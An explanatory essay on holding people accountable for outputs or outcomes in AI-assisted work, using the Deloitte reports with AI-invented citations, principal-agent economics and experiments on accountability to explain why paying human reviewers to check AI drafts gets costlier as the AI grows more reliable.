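# Outcomes and outputs as the measure of accountability in AI-assisted work, and how incentives shape human oversight

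## What is the difference between an output and an outcome?

An output is what a piece of work produces, such as a report, a decision, a reply to a customer or a code change. An outcome is the output's effect on the people it is meant to serve, such as a patient's recovery or a problem that stays solved. Accountability means having to explain one's work to someone who can reward or penalise it, and the explanation may have to cover the output or the outcome. Managers and governments were arguing about which of the two to ask for long before artificial intelligence (AI) began drafting reports and replies.

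### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government suspends or cancels the welfare payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for work. Software carries out much of the framework, and the department wanted to know whether the software's rules matched the law. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte had to deliver two documents, a statement of assurance and a final report with options for improvement, according to a letter from the firm that the Department of Finance (2025) later released.

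Deloitte dated the final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it in August. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, then noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of and wrongly attributed it to a colleague of his. The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says he found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. The worst was a quotation attributed to a federal judge, which the report cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

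Deloitte explained to the Department of Finance that, just before delivery, its team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. It said staff had reviewed the results and corrected some errors, but not all.

Deloitte handed over both documents on time, so in one sense it delivered what the contract required. But the final payment depended on a report that met professional quality standards, as the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) reminded the firm when it asked for the last instalment back. Deloitte repaid that instalment, A$97,587.11, or roughly 22% of the fee, and kept the rest. It insisted throughout that the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged, and the department agreed that the substance was the same. Rudge replied that a false quotation from a judge is more than a cosmetic error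 in what amounts to an audit of legal compliance. He has a point, and the assurance that nothing of substance had changed came from a review that Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed another round of corrections in February 2026.

All of this concerns the output, whereas the outcome is what happens to the jobseekers. The Australian news agency AAP reported that the system automatically ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, although a 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider each person's circumstances first. An outcome worth paying for would be a system that no longer ends payments without that step. Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, set a test of that kind in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful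 administration* in August 2026, when he said he would restart the paused penalties only once he was satisfied that they would operate within the law. The department restarted two of them on 26 October 2026, expects to restart the others in early 2027, and has begun inviting people to claim compensation.

It is hard to tell how much of that progress is due to Deloitte. The firm examined the department's software but neither the human decisions made under the framework nor the systems of partner agencies, according to the department's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a separate legal review were also working on the problem. The report's invented footnotes don't show whether it helped to repair the system. The refund doesn't show this either, because it reflected only the quality of the document.

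A similar case arose a year later in Western Australia, which had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Critics found references to sources that do not exist. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Guardian Australia then found faulty sums: two costs that add up to A$659 million appeared as a total of A$399 million. The government was again told that the errors did not affect the findings, but the penalty was much harsher this time. It asked for the whole fee back and suspended the firm from most state work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, a rewrite of an ABC News story.

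### From inputs to outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes use a results chain to set out the steps between money and effect. Inputs are the resources, activities are what people and machines do with them, and outputs and outcomes follow. Some versions add a final link, impact, for long-run effects on society.

Suppose a woman has returned a faulty kettle to an online shop and writes to ask where her refund is. An AI system reads her message and the order record and drafts a reply, which an employee reads and sends. The reply thanks her for her patience and explains that refunds arrive within ten working days of the shop receiving the item. It is courteous, went out in four minutes, and states the shop's policy accurately.

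But the warehouse has logged the kettle under another customer's order, so no refund is coming. The woman waits two weeks and writes again. The shop's records now show two prompt replies where one might have been enough, and anyone who counts replies will conclude that the team has become more productive. If an employee had phoned the warehouse and then sent her a curt, misspelled note, the output would have been worse but the outcome better.

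| Link in the chain | The kettle | What the shop knows that afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | AI subscription, order records, the employee's time | What each of them costs |
| Activities | The AI system drafts; the employee reads and sends | How long the draft was open, though not how closely the employee read it |
| Output | One polite reply | Its full text and the time it took |
| Outcome | The customer has her money, or she does not | Nothing yet |

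The right-hand column largely explains why organisations fall back on outputs. Outcomes arrive late and depend on other people. The refund could fail because the customer's bank rejected the transfer, which is not the fault of whoever wrote the reply. So the shop uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome it wants. A common one is to count a case as resolved when the customer does not write back within some number of days. That is closer to the outcome than a count of replies, but it also counts cases where the customer gave up.

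### What a finished-looking document used to prove

An employer or client usually cannot see how carefully someone worked, so they have to base pay on signs of care. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden effort. For a long time, a document's appearance was a fairly good sign. To write a complete footnote, with publisher, year and page numbers, someone normally had to find the book or at least a reliable reference to it. Faking these details was tedious, so a complete footnote was some evidence of the work behind it.

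Generative AI removes most of that cost, and a little arithmetic brings out the effect. The figures are invented. Suppose that seven reports in ten come from careful teams, and that before AI 95% of careful reports, but only 20% of careless ones, had immaculate references. A client who opens a report and finds immaculate references can then put the chance that the team was careful at

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92.

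If the careless teams start using a tool that formats everything, so that 95% of their reports look immaculate too, the same calculation gives 0.70. That is what the client believed before opening the file, so the client has learned nothing from the well-formatted references. The number of replies or reports is similarly uninformative when a draft takes seconds, because it mainly reflects how often somebody requested one.

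In a real example from the Deloitte papers, an official emailed the firm a list of "some initial formatting issues" in the footnotes and references three days before the report was due. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released the email under freedom of information law. The list has twelve items, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. It may not have been the department's whole check, but this kind of check catches a genuine source with a stray space in its web address and misses an invented book because there is no link to test. Someone went through the references one at a time only after the press enquiries, marking each as accurate or in need of review, with "Unable to find" beside several.

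The client was also poorly placed to learn how much care Deloitte had taken. On 2 September 2025, the firm wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI tools' output in accordance with their training and its policies. On 14 October, in its chief executive's letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless perhaps a review took place but was poor. The client could not have told from the report which statement was true.

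The worker's judgment may also suffer. In *From Better Outputs to Better Outcomes*, Krass interviewed Michael Schrage, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who described people handing a little more to the AI each time it does well. "You're still hitting your output numbers," he said, while your judgment declines. Schrage has observed this in his classes and clients but was not reporting a measurement. If he is right, a manager who watches only output numbers would be among the last to notice the decline.

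### Reviewer, firm and vendor

When an AI-assisted output goes wrong, at least three parties might have to answer for it. The reviewer checks the AI's work before or after it takes effect. The firm that uses the AI decides how many reviewers to employ, what they can look up and how to pay them. The vendor sells the AI system and usually doesn't know of the customer affected.

Each sees a different part of the chain. The employee who sent the reply could have caught the error only by looking at the warehouse log, and the shop decided whether she had access to the log and five minutes to read it. Human oversight means people checking AI work with the time, knowledge and authority to correct or stop it. An employee who has thirty seconds for each draft and can't open the log exercises little oversight, even if she is called a reviewer. If the shop judges her by the number of replies she sends,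 it gives her a reason not to check. The vendor may charge by the user, by the amount of text or, as some now do, by the resolved case, and its pricing affects how much it cares whether the refund arrived.

In the Deloitte case, the firm was partly its own vendor, because the team used both ChatGPT and MyAssist, a platform Deloitte had built on OpenAI's models. Deloitte repaid the money and apologised. The partner responsible for the report was leaving by December 2025, according to the Australian Financial Review story *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). In its letters, Deloitte traced the false citations to the AI tools but did not try to pass responsibility to the company that made the models.

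### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

This problem predates AI. The management scholar Steven Kerr's short 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One of his examples is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay medical claims accurately, but measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they receive too little and seldom when they receive too much, so new employees soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" In effect, the company rewarded staff for avoiding complaints. Kerr did not think the staff lazy or dishonest. They had understood the system correctly, and he blamed whoever had designed the rewards.

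Governments have faced the same choice on a larger scale. New Zealand, in two laws of 1988 and 1989, put department heads on fixed-term contracts and made them answerable for outputs, the goods and services their departments produced. Ministers decided which outputs to buy and answered to the public for the outcomes. This division made sense because a department head controls how many inspections the department carries out and how well, but the accident rate also depends on the economy, the weather and what employers do. It seems unfair to dismiss someone for things they can't control. Economists who study contracts and psychologists who study judgment have since worked on how far to hold people to results they only partly control. A decade after New Zealand's reforms, Australia took the other approach, and from its 1999–2000 budget parliament voted money under headings that named outcomes.

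The New Zealand system made departments more efficient and their costs much easier to see. But in a 1996 review commissioned by the New Zealand government, the American political scientist Allen Schick described a weakness. Managers with a detailed list of outputs tended to treat it as the limit of their duty, so nobody felt responsible for work that wasn't specified. In 2012 the government added ten targets for results, including less crime and fewer long-term welfare recipients, and made groups of chief executives jointly accountable for them.

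## When should people answer for results, and when for how they work?

Whether people should answer for their results depends mainly on how much an employer can learn about their work from those results. A department head in New Zealand could run excellent inspections in a year when accidents rose, and a negligent one could have few accidents by luck. Economists have worked out how pay should allow for such luck. Psychologists have asked whether people think better when they must defend their results or their methods.

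### The informativeness principle

In *Moral hazard and observability*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1979) studied jobs where effort is hidden, the result depends partly on chance, and the worker dislikes both effort and risk. Tying pay to the result motivates such a worker, who will want a higher average wage in return for an income that varies with luck. Holmstrom showed that further information, such as a supervisor's report, allows a better contract if and only if it adds to what the result already shows about effort. Economists now call this the informativeness principle.

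For an employer who is indifferent to risk, the best contract sets the worker's pay, s, so that

1/U′(s) = λ + μ × (f_a / f).

U′(s) is what one more dollar is worth to the worker. It falls as pay rises, so the left-hand side rises with pay. On the right, f is the probability of what the employer has observed, and f_a is the change in that probability when the worker tries slightly harder. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ, which is always positive, is larger when effort is harder to induce. If more effort would not have changed the probability, f_a is zero and pay should stay at the level set by λ.

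In one of Holmstrom's examples, farm workers on a share of the harvest should not have to answer for the loss if a natural disaster destroys the crop. In another, a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running should get more if it stops because of a part outside his control than if it stops because of a part he is responsible for. By the same reasoning, the client in the earlier example should not pay extra for immaculate references once every team has a tool that produces them.

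Holmstrom showed that even imperfect information about a worker's conduct, such as what an employer learns from casual supervision, can leave both sides better off if it costs nothing to collect and write into the contract. When it does cost something, the employer can limit the expense by checking the worker's conduct only after a bad result or in randomly chosen cases.

Holmström's proof does not show how much a signal is worth, and it may be very little. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies contracts with limited liability, where pay cannot fall below zero, and finds that the gain from a more precise signal shrinks towards nothing as the incentive problem gets milder. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) likewise shows that informativeness alone does not determine whether a signal belongs in a contract.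 Many real contracts also depart from Holmström's principle. When the oil price rises, nearly all oil companies make money whoever runs them, yet chief executives' bonuses often ignore how the rest of the industry did, according to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*.

### Why a clean record proves little

The principle is awkward for anyone who wants to judge reviewers of AI work by outcomes. Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on 200 cases and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which comes to one error on average. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets any given case through wrong with probability 0.0025, so the chance that no error slips past is

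0.9975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If 0.5% of items contain an error, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten has about a 90% chance of missing none across 200 items (0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A reviewer who approves everything unread still has a 37% chance of a clean record.

If an employer thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be careful (catching nine in ten errors) or less careful (catching half), a batch of 200 cases with no missed errors should raise its estimate that she is careful from 50% to only 60%. A missed error is stronger evidence and should lower the estimate to about 19%. But an employer who dismissed everyone who missed an error would lose nearly one in ten careful reviewers with each batch.

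When a reviewer's catch rate rises from 90% to 91%, her chance of a clean record goes up by about 1%, while her chance of exactly one missed error goes down by about 9%. Under Holmstrom's formula, pay should follow those proportions, with a slight bonus for a clean record and a heavy penalty for a miss. Few people would take such a job, and where pay can't fall below zero, the employer may be unable to impose the penalty.

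Judging reviewers on more cases helps, but it takes a long time. Over 4,000 cases, the half-hearted reviewer would miss ten errors on average and the careful one would miss two. An employer who treats six or more misses as careless would then wrongly clear about 7% of half-hearted reviewers and wrongly blame about 2% of careful ones. At 20 minutes a case, this would take 167 eight-hour days, and longer if the AI were more accurate. The calculation also assumes that someone eventually discovers every missed error.

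### Paying for one task out of several

Because outcomes are slow to appear and noisy, an employer may prefer to pay for something it can count, such as closed cases. Suppose the employer pays 4 dollars a case, and a case takes 10 minutes if the reviewer approves the AI's draft unchecked and 20 minutes if she checks it. In an eight-hour day she can close 48 unchecked cases and earn 192 dollars, or close 24 checked cases and earn half as much, 96 dollars.

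The shop could pay 8 dollars for each checked case, which would raise pay for the careful day to 192 dollars as well. But the shop can't see whether a reviewer checked, so one who ticked "checked" on 48 cases without looking at any would earn 384 dollars.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model of jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They had in mind, among other things, an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for measured work, and the worker decides how to divide her attention. If the employer can measure the volume of work without error but can't measure its quality, the best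 rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × d.

B₁ is the value to the employer of an additional unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of an additional unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each additional unit of measured work displaces. Suppose closing another case is worth 5 dollars to the employer, another check is worth 6 dollars, and each additional case displaces half a check. The best piece rate is then B₁ − B₂d = 5 − 6 × 0.5 = 2 dollars. The rate should be lower still if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

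The result is starker when the worker can move attention freely between tasks, as in the piece-rate example, where ten minutes of checking could always have gone to another case. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a home. The client can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. On a fixed wage, he works until he starts to mind the work, and he is willing to divide his time as the client wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads him to put all his attention into speed. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

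Real people are less extreme than the model implies. Some reviewers paid 4 dollars a case would keep checking because they would be ashamed not to. The model is therefore more convincing about the direction of a piece rate's effect than about its size.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but only weakly tests it. Electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where each person's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Other differences between employees and independent businesses could explain part of either pattern.

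Their paper also recommends that employers put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and the tasks that are hard to measure in another. For AI-assisted work, this suggests that the person whose pay depends on closing cases should not also check them.

Psychologists often claim that pay weakens people's inner motivation to do a job well. Writers call this "crowding out", but they also use the phrase for the displacement of one task by another. When one task displaces another, the reviewer on piece rates may care about accuracy as much as she ever did and merely have found a better-paid use for her ten minutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument even relies on some inner motivation, since they assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive.

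The difference affects whether an employer can undo the damage by returning to a flat wage. If the piece rate only redirected effort, checking should recover. If it wore away reviewers' interest in getting things right, checking may stay low. An employer who notices that reviewers on piece rates are skimming can't tell from this which has happened, though redirected effort is enough to explain it, since careful checking leaves time for fewer paid items.

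### What managers can see

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted government agencies by whether their managers can see the work as people do it and whether they can see its results. He called the day-to-day work "outputs", though it is closer to what a results chain calls activities. The jobs in the last column are not his examples.

| Type of agency | What managers can see | Example from Wilson | Comparable AI-assisted job |
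|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Work and results | Social Security Administration, which pays pensions | Correcting figures that AI has copied from invoices, which later payments confirm |
| Procedural | Work only | Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces | Checking an AI-drafted safety assessment |
| Craft | Results only | Forest Service, whose rangers work far from their supervisors | Fixing AI-written code alone, where the program then runs or crashes |
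| Coping | Neither | Schools | Using AI advice in private conversations with families |

Outcome accountability is feasible in production and craft agencies, and process accountability is feasible in production and procedural ones. In a coping agency, such as a school, there is little evidence on which to base either. The head teacher can't sit in every classroom, and what a child has learned depends on much besides the teacher.

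Software can record every click in an AI-assisted job, but the logs can't show how closely anyone read. A manager who studies them may believe he runs a procedural agency, where managers can see the work but not its results, when his agency is much closer to a coping one, where they can see neither.

### What experiments have found

Wilson's scheme covers which kind of accountability is possible. Psychologists have studied how each kind affects people's thinking, in experiments where accountability need not involve money. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments up to 1999 in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think most carefully when they learn in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment. Under other conditions, accountability could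 have no effect or strengthen a bias, and Hall (2015) also describes mixed results. People who know what their audience wants to hear may just say it. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good."

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran one of the experiments behind the preference for process accountability. Participants judged other people's attitudes and estimated how likely each judgment was to be right. Those who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities. For example, the judgments they called 70% likely were right closer to 70% of the time. The researchers compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling the batter how to get one.

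Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found two weaknesses in this literature. First, participants who answered for process usually didn't know which procedures the experimenters considered good, so it was safest for them to think broadly. Employees generally know what their managers approve of and can stick to that. Second, the process groups often expected an interview about their reasoning, which treats a person with some respect, while several outcome groups were only offered a bonus. This difference in treatment may partly explain the apparent benefit of process accountability.

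The benefit of process accountability is also less general than it first seemed. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people combined several cues into a judgment. Process accountability led to better judgments on relatively simple tasks, where people could weigh the cues one by one, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit in their 2017 paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

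Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that lasted ten months. In 2014 and 2015, 1,850 forecasters estimated the probability of world events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. The forecasters received 90 minutes of training, and the researchers then assigned them at random to answer for accuracy, for process, or for both in equal parts.

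Half of the process score reflected habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings of the written explanations by trained forecasters outside the competing groups. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

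| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often an explanation led its reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People accountable for outcomes made the most accurate forecasts, while people accountable for process wrote the most persuasive explanations. Being persuaded usually helped, since 85% of the changed forecasts moved in the right direction, whichever group had written the explanation. A group with no accountability did much worse than its own comparison group (0.411 against 0.282, where lower is better), but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched.

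The outcome forecasters' advantage in accuracy was smaller among individuals than in the averaged forecasts. Among individuals it was only 0.018 on the Brier score, and it disappeared on another measure. It also took time to develop, since outcome and process forecasters did about equally well on early questions. And the experiment judged everyone by accuracy, though only some of them had been told to pursue it. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that answering for results generally makes people think worse.

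Few reviewers of AI work get feedback as frequent and precise as the forecasters did. On average, three of the forecasters' questions closed each month, and those who answered for outcomes then received a score that reflected exactly how far off they had been. There may be only one error in a reviewer's 200 cases, and she may never hear about it if she misses it. People also learn little from results that are mostly luck. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 University of Pennsylvania thesis, found that accountability generally failed to improve judgment on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse.

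### When good process turns into box-ticking

Process accountability seems the obvious alternative when results are this noisy, but it has drawbacks. The usual objection is that an organisation writes down its best practice, new employees learn it as the way things are done, and after some years they follow it without remembering the reason. An employee who followed the process can also defend a bad result, so she has little reason to depart from the process when it is wrong. Patil and colleagues add that close monitoring can signal distrust, and that experiments have found people less creative and less trustworthy under it.

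Process rules for AI review are especially easy to game because review is easy to imitate. If a workplace requires reviewers to keep each draft open for two minutes, they will do so whether or not they read it. Chang and colleagues told their forecasters in general terms how they calculated process scores but withheld the exact variables and formulas. An employer can hardly keep a rule secret, though, while disciplining people for breaking it.

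But a process can be worth following even if it is a poor basis for judging people. Forecasters who reported using the training guidelines more often were more accurate in all three groups, including the group that answered only for outcomes, so in that experiment, at least, the guidelines had not become an empty ritual.

Managers don't always choose between the two kinds of accountability on evidence like this. In a study that Patil and colleagues describe, American liberals and conservatives tended to favour strict outcome accountability for people they distrusted. Liberals favoured it for companies' hiring managers, and conservatives for public school teachers. Both sides called for stricter targets when told that people they distrusted had cheated on their targets, but blamed the system when the cheats were people they trusted.

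Critics blame intelligence analysts for missing a threat, and later for warning of one that never materialised. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it encourages symbolic changes over real reform. As a first step, they propose that both political camps agree in advance on how to measure accuracy.

### When a mixture does better

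The forecasters who answered for both accuracy and process were individually about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of the process group. Holding people accountable for both therefore makes most sense where an organisation needs accurate judgments and also needs people to share what they have learned. This applies to reviewers of AI work, because explaining an error that one reviewer catches can help the others recognise similar ones.

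Holding people to account for both results and how they work can also go wrong. Patil and colleagues report that people under two competing demands often concentrate on one and neglect the other. They are likely to favor the one that pays more. The reviewer paid 4 dollars a case would probably still skim if she also received a quarterly mark for thoroughness. Some banks avoid the conflict by limiting the risks their investment staff may take and rewarding returns only within those limits. Deciding how much weight to give each part is harder, and the same problem arises in contracts with AI vendors.

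Holmstrom's analysis suggests another way to combine the two, in which a bad result leads to a review of how the work was done. Under company law, courts similarly judge a failed business decision by whether the directors were properly informed and acted in good faith. In the case of the returned kettle, the shop could pay its staff a flat wage and review how they handled any refund that failed to arrive. If the employee had access to the warehouse log and never opened it, she bears some responsibility. If she opened it and the entry was misleading, or if the shop had never given her access, the fault lies elsewhere. The shop would also need to check a few random cases without complaints, because some customers give up without writing again.

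## Why does careful checking cost more to sustain as AI gets better?

As an AI system becomes more reliable, a reviewer finds fewer errors to correct, but each check takes as much effort as before. An employer who pays for results must therefore offer her more and more to keep her checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, they think a firm may respond by limiting or delaying its use of AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

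### The price of one check

Suppose the AI makes an error with probability p, and a check costs the reviewer c dollars' worth of effort and catches an error with probability q. The employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays her R for each output that turns out to be correct and nothing for a wrong one. If she approves a draft unread, it is correct with probability 1 − p. If she checks it, the probability rises to 1 − p + pq. Checking therefore adds pqR to her expected pay, and it is worth her while only if

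R ≥ c/(pq).

If c is $1 and her checks catch every error, R has to be $10 when the AI errs 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. If her checks catch only half of the errors, each figure doubles.

At an error rate of 1%, a careful reviewer earns 100 dollars per output for a dollar's worth of effort, but she would earn 99 dollars on average if she never opened a draft, so almost none of the money compensates her for checking.

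The formula also assumes that she handles a fixed number of cases. The reviewer in the earlier piece-rate example could close 48 unchecked cases a day or 24 checked ones. If she earned R for each correct case, she would make at most 24R a day by checking and 48(1 − p)R by not checking, so she would earn more by not checking whenever the AI is right over half the time. Raising R would not help, because it raises both amounts in proportion. An employer who pays this way also has to control how many cases each reviewer receives.

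### Why fines would be cheaper

Checking would cost far less if the employer could fine people. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten. The employer could pay her 1.11 dollars per case and fine her 1,111 dollars for each error that gets through. If she reads nothing, she can expect to lose her whole wage in fines. If she checks, her expected fines are about 11 cents a case, which leaves her a dollar for her effort. After fines, the employer spends about a dollar a case on average.

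Under limited liability, the employer can't impose such a fine. It can only withhold a reward, so the reward must be as large as the fine would have been, and the employer has to pay it for nearly every case. That raises the cost from about 1 dollar a case to about 1,111. There are good reasons for limited liability. Even this careful reviewer would let an error through about once in 10,000 cases, and many people could not afford the fine.

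### Other ways of paying for accuracy

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves two theorems about how far a cleverer pay scheme can avoid the problem. In the paper's model, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and the pay rule chooses how much effort to make. More effort gives her a better chance of catching an error, and her pay is never negative.

The first theorem concerns linear schemes, such as a fixed amount per correct output, and a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. To sustain any given level of effort, her expected pay per task must be at least

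C/p,

where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. The second theorem allows any rule that depends only on which outputs were correct, as long as a further correct output never reduces her pay. Expected pay must then be at least

μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)).

Here μ converts money into its value to the reviewer, and μ⁻¹ does the reverse. If the reviewer values every dollar equally, the bound is C log(1/p).

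The proof of the second theorem starts from the fact that a little more effort improves accuracy only in proportion to p. The value of her pay therefore has to rise with accuracy at a rate of at least C/(1 − x), where x is the share of outputs that are correct. That rate grows without limit as x approaches 1, and integrating it produces the logarithm.

Both bounds grow without limit as the AI improves, but 1/p grows much faster than log(1/p). When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold while log(1/p) only triples, from 2.3 to 6.9. An employer might be able to accept a cost that triples. But the logarithm is only a lower bound, and the theorem doesn't show that any practical scheme comes close to it.

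The same theorems apply to random spot checks of accuracy. Suppose the employer examines one output in ten and pays only for those it finds correct. A reviewer who skips a check is then a tenth as likely to lose the reward because of it, so at an error rate of 0.1% the reward has to rise from 1,000 to 10,000 dollars. The employer pays it a tenth as often, so the average stays at 1,000 dollars per output. Spot checks spare the employer the work of examining every output, but they don't reduce what it spends on pay. The theorems don't apply to spot checks of the reviewer's conduct, such as whether she opened the warehouse log, because these give the shop evidence other than accuracy.

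Comparing reviewers with one another doesn't help either. In *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, Bohren and Kravitz (2013) studied a firm that can neither verify its workers' output nor pay them a negative wage. The firm does best by assigning some tasks to more than one worker to monitor them. That works less well when both workers start from the same AI draft, because two reviewers who approve it unread will always agree, while one who corrects an error will disagree with a colleague who missed it.

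The second theorem has a limited scope, however, because its proof keeps the number of tasks fixed and requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could instead judge longer batches as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer could offer one prize of 1,600 dollars for 1,000 outputs without a mistake. A reviewer who reads nothing would win with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If her checks are perfect, she would be certain to win by checking everything, which would take effort worth 1,000 dollars to her. The prize is large enough to make checking everything her best choice, and it comes to 1.60 dollars per output instead of 1,000 dollars. At an error rate of 0.01%, a prize of 16,000 dollars for 10,000 outputs would work for the same amount per output.

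To award such a prize, the employer must find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, which may take months or never happen. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would need a larger prize and would still lose it through bad luck in about one batch in ten. Once she hears of a missed error, she has no reason to check the rest of the batch. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting known errors among the cases so that reviewers encounter errors more often than the AI makes them.

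### When less checking is efficient

Less checking is sometimes the right response to better AI. If an uncaught error costs the firm 500 dollars and the AI errs 0.1% of the time, a perfect check saves 50 cents on average and costs a dollar, so it isn't worth doing. If an error costs 5,000 dollars, the check saves 5 dollars on average and is worth doing. But the reward needed to induce it is still 1,000 dollars per output, because the formula for that reward, c/(pq), doesn't include the firm's loss.

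No sensible firm would pay 1,000 dollars to save 5. At this error rate, a firm that pays for accuracy one output at a time gains only if an error would cost more than a million dollars. So when an error would cost between 1,000 and a million dollars, checking is worth its cost but the firm won't pay for it. That range is 100 to 10,000 dollars at an error rate of 1%, and only 10 to 100 dollars at 10%.

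One invented example illustrates all three of Bastani and Cachon's responses. Suppose an error costs 5,000 dollars, checks are perfect, the AI is free, and an employee can do the job by hand, without mistakes, for 30 dollars.

| AI error rate | Reward per output that keeps a reviewer checking | Expected loss per output if nobody checks | Firm's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $500 | AI with a reviewer, at $10 |
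| 1% | $100 | $50 | Work by hand, at $30 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 | AI alone, at $5 |

At a 1% error rate the firm doesn't use AI, and at 0.1% it uses AI without a reviewer. If a vendor offered it the 10% and 1% systems at the same price, it would choose the worse one, because its costs would be 10 dollars per output instead of 30. If the firm could see whether the reviewer checked, it could have careful review for a dollar in every row. In this example, the firm is worst off with a mid-quality AI system. Once the system is good enough, the firm gains from further improvement even if nobody checks.

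The idea that a firm might want less reliable AI is older than Bastani and Cachon's paper. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an organisation that can leave the final decision to a person or to an AI system. If the organisation wants the person to make an effort, it is more likely to let her decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability. In the best case, according to Fast Company's *Why organizations might want to design and train less-than-perfect AI*, an imperfect system fails often enough to keep the people working with it attentive.

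An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Collins discusses in *Human-AI collaboration*, gives some support for this. Recruiters judged résumés with the help of better or worse AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one were more alert and more critical. A firm would gain from the worse AI only if the recruiters' extra alertness made up for the AI's extra errors.

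A better solution is AI whose failures people can predict, which Knowledge at Wharton also lists among the paper's lessons. Suppose a system errs 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall within a tenth of the cases, which the reviewer can recognise. The error rate in those cases is 10%, so a reward of 10 dollars is enough for them, and she doesn't need to check the rest. The average cost falls from 100 dollars per case to 1 dollar.

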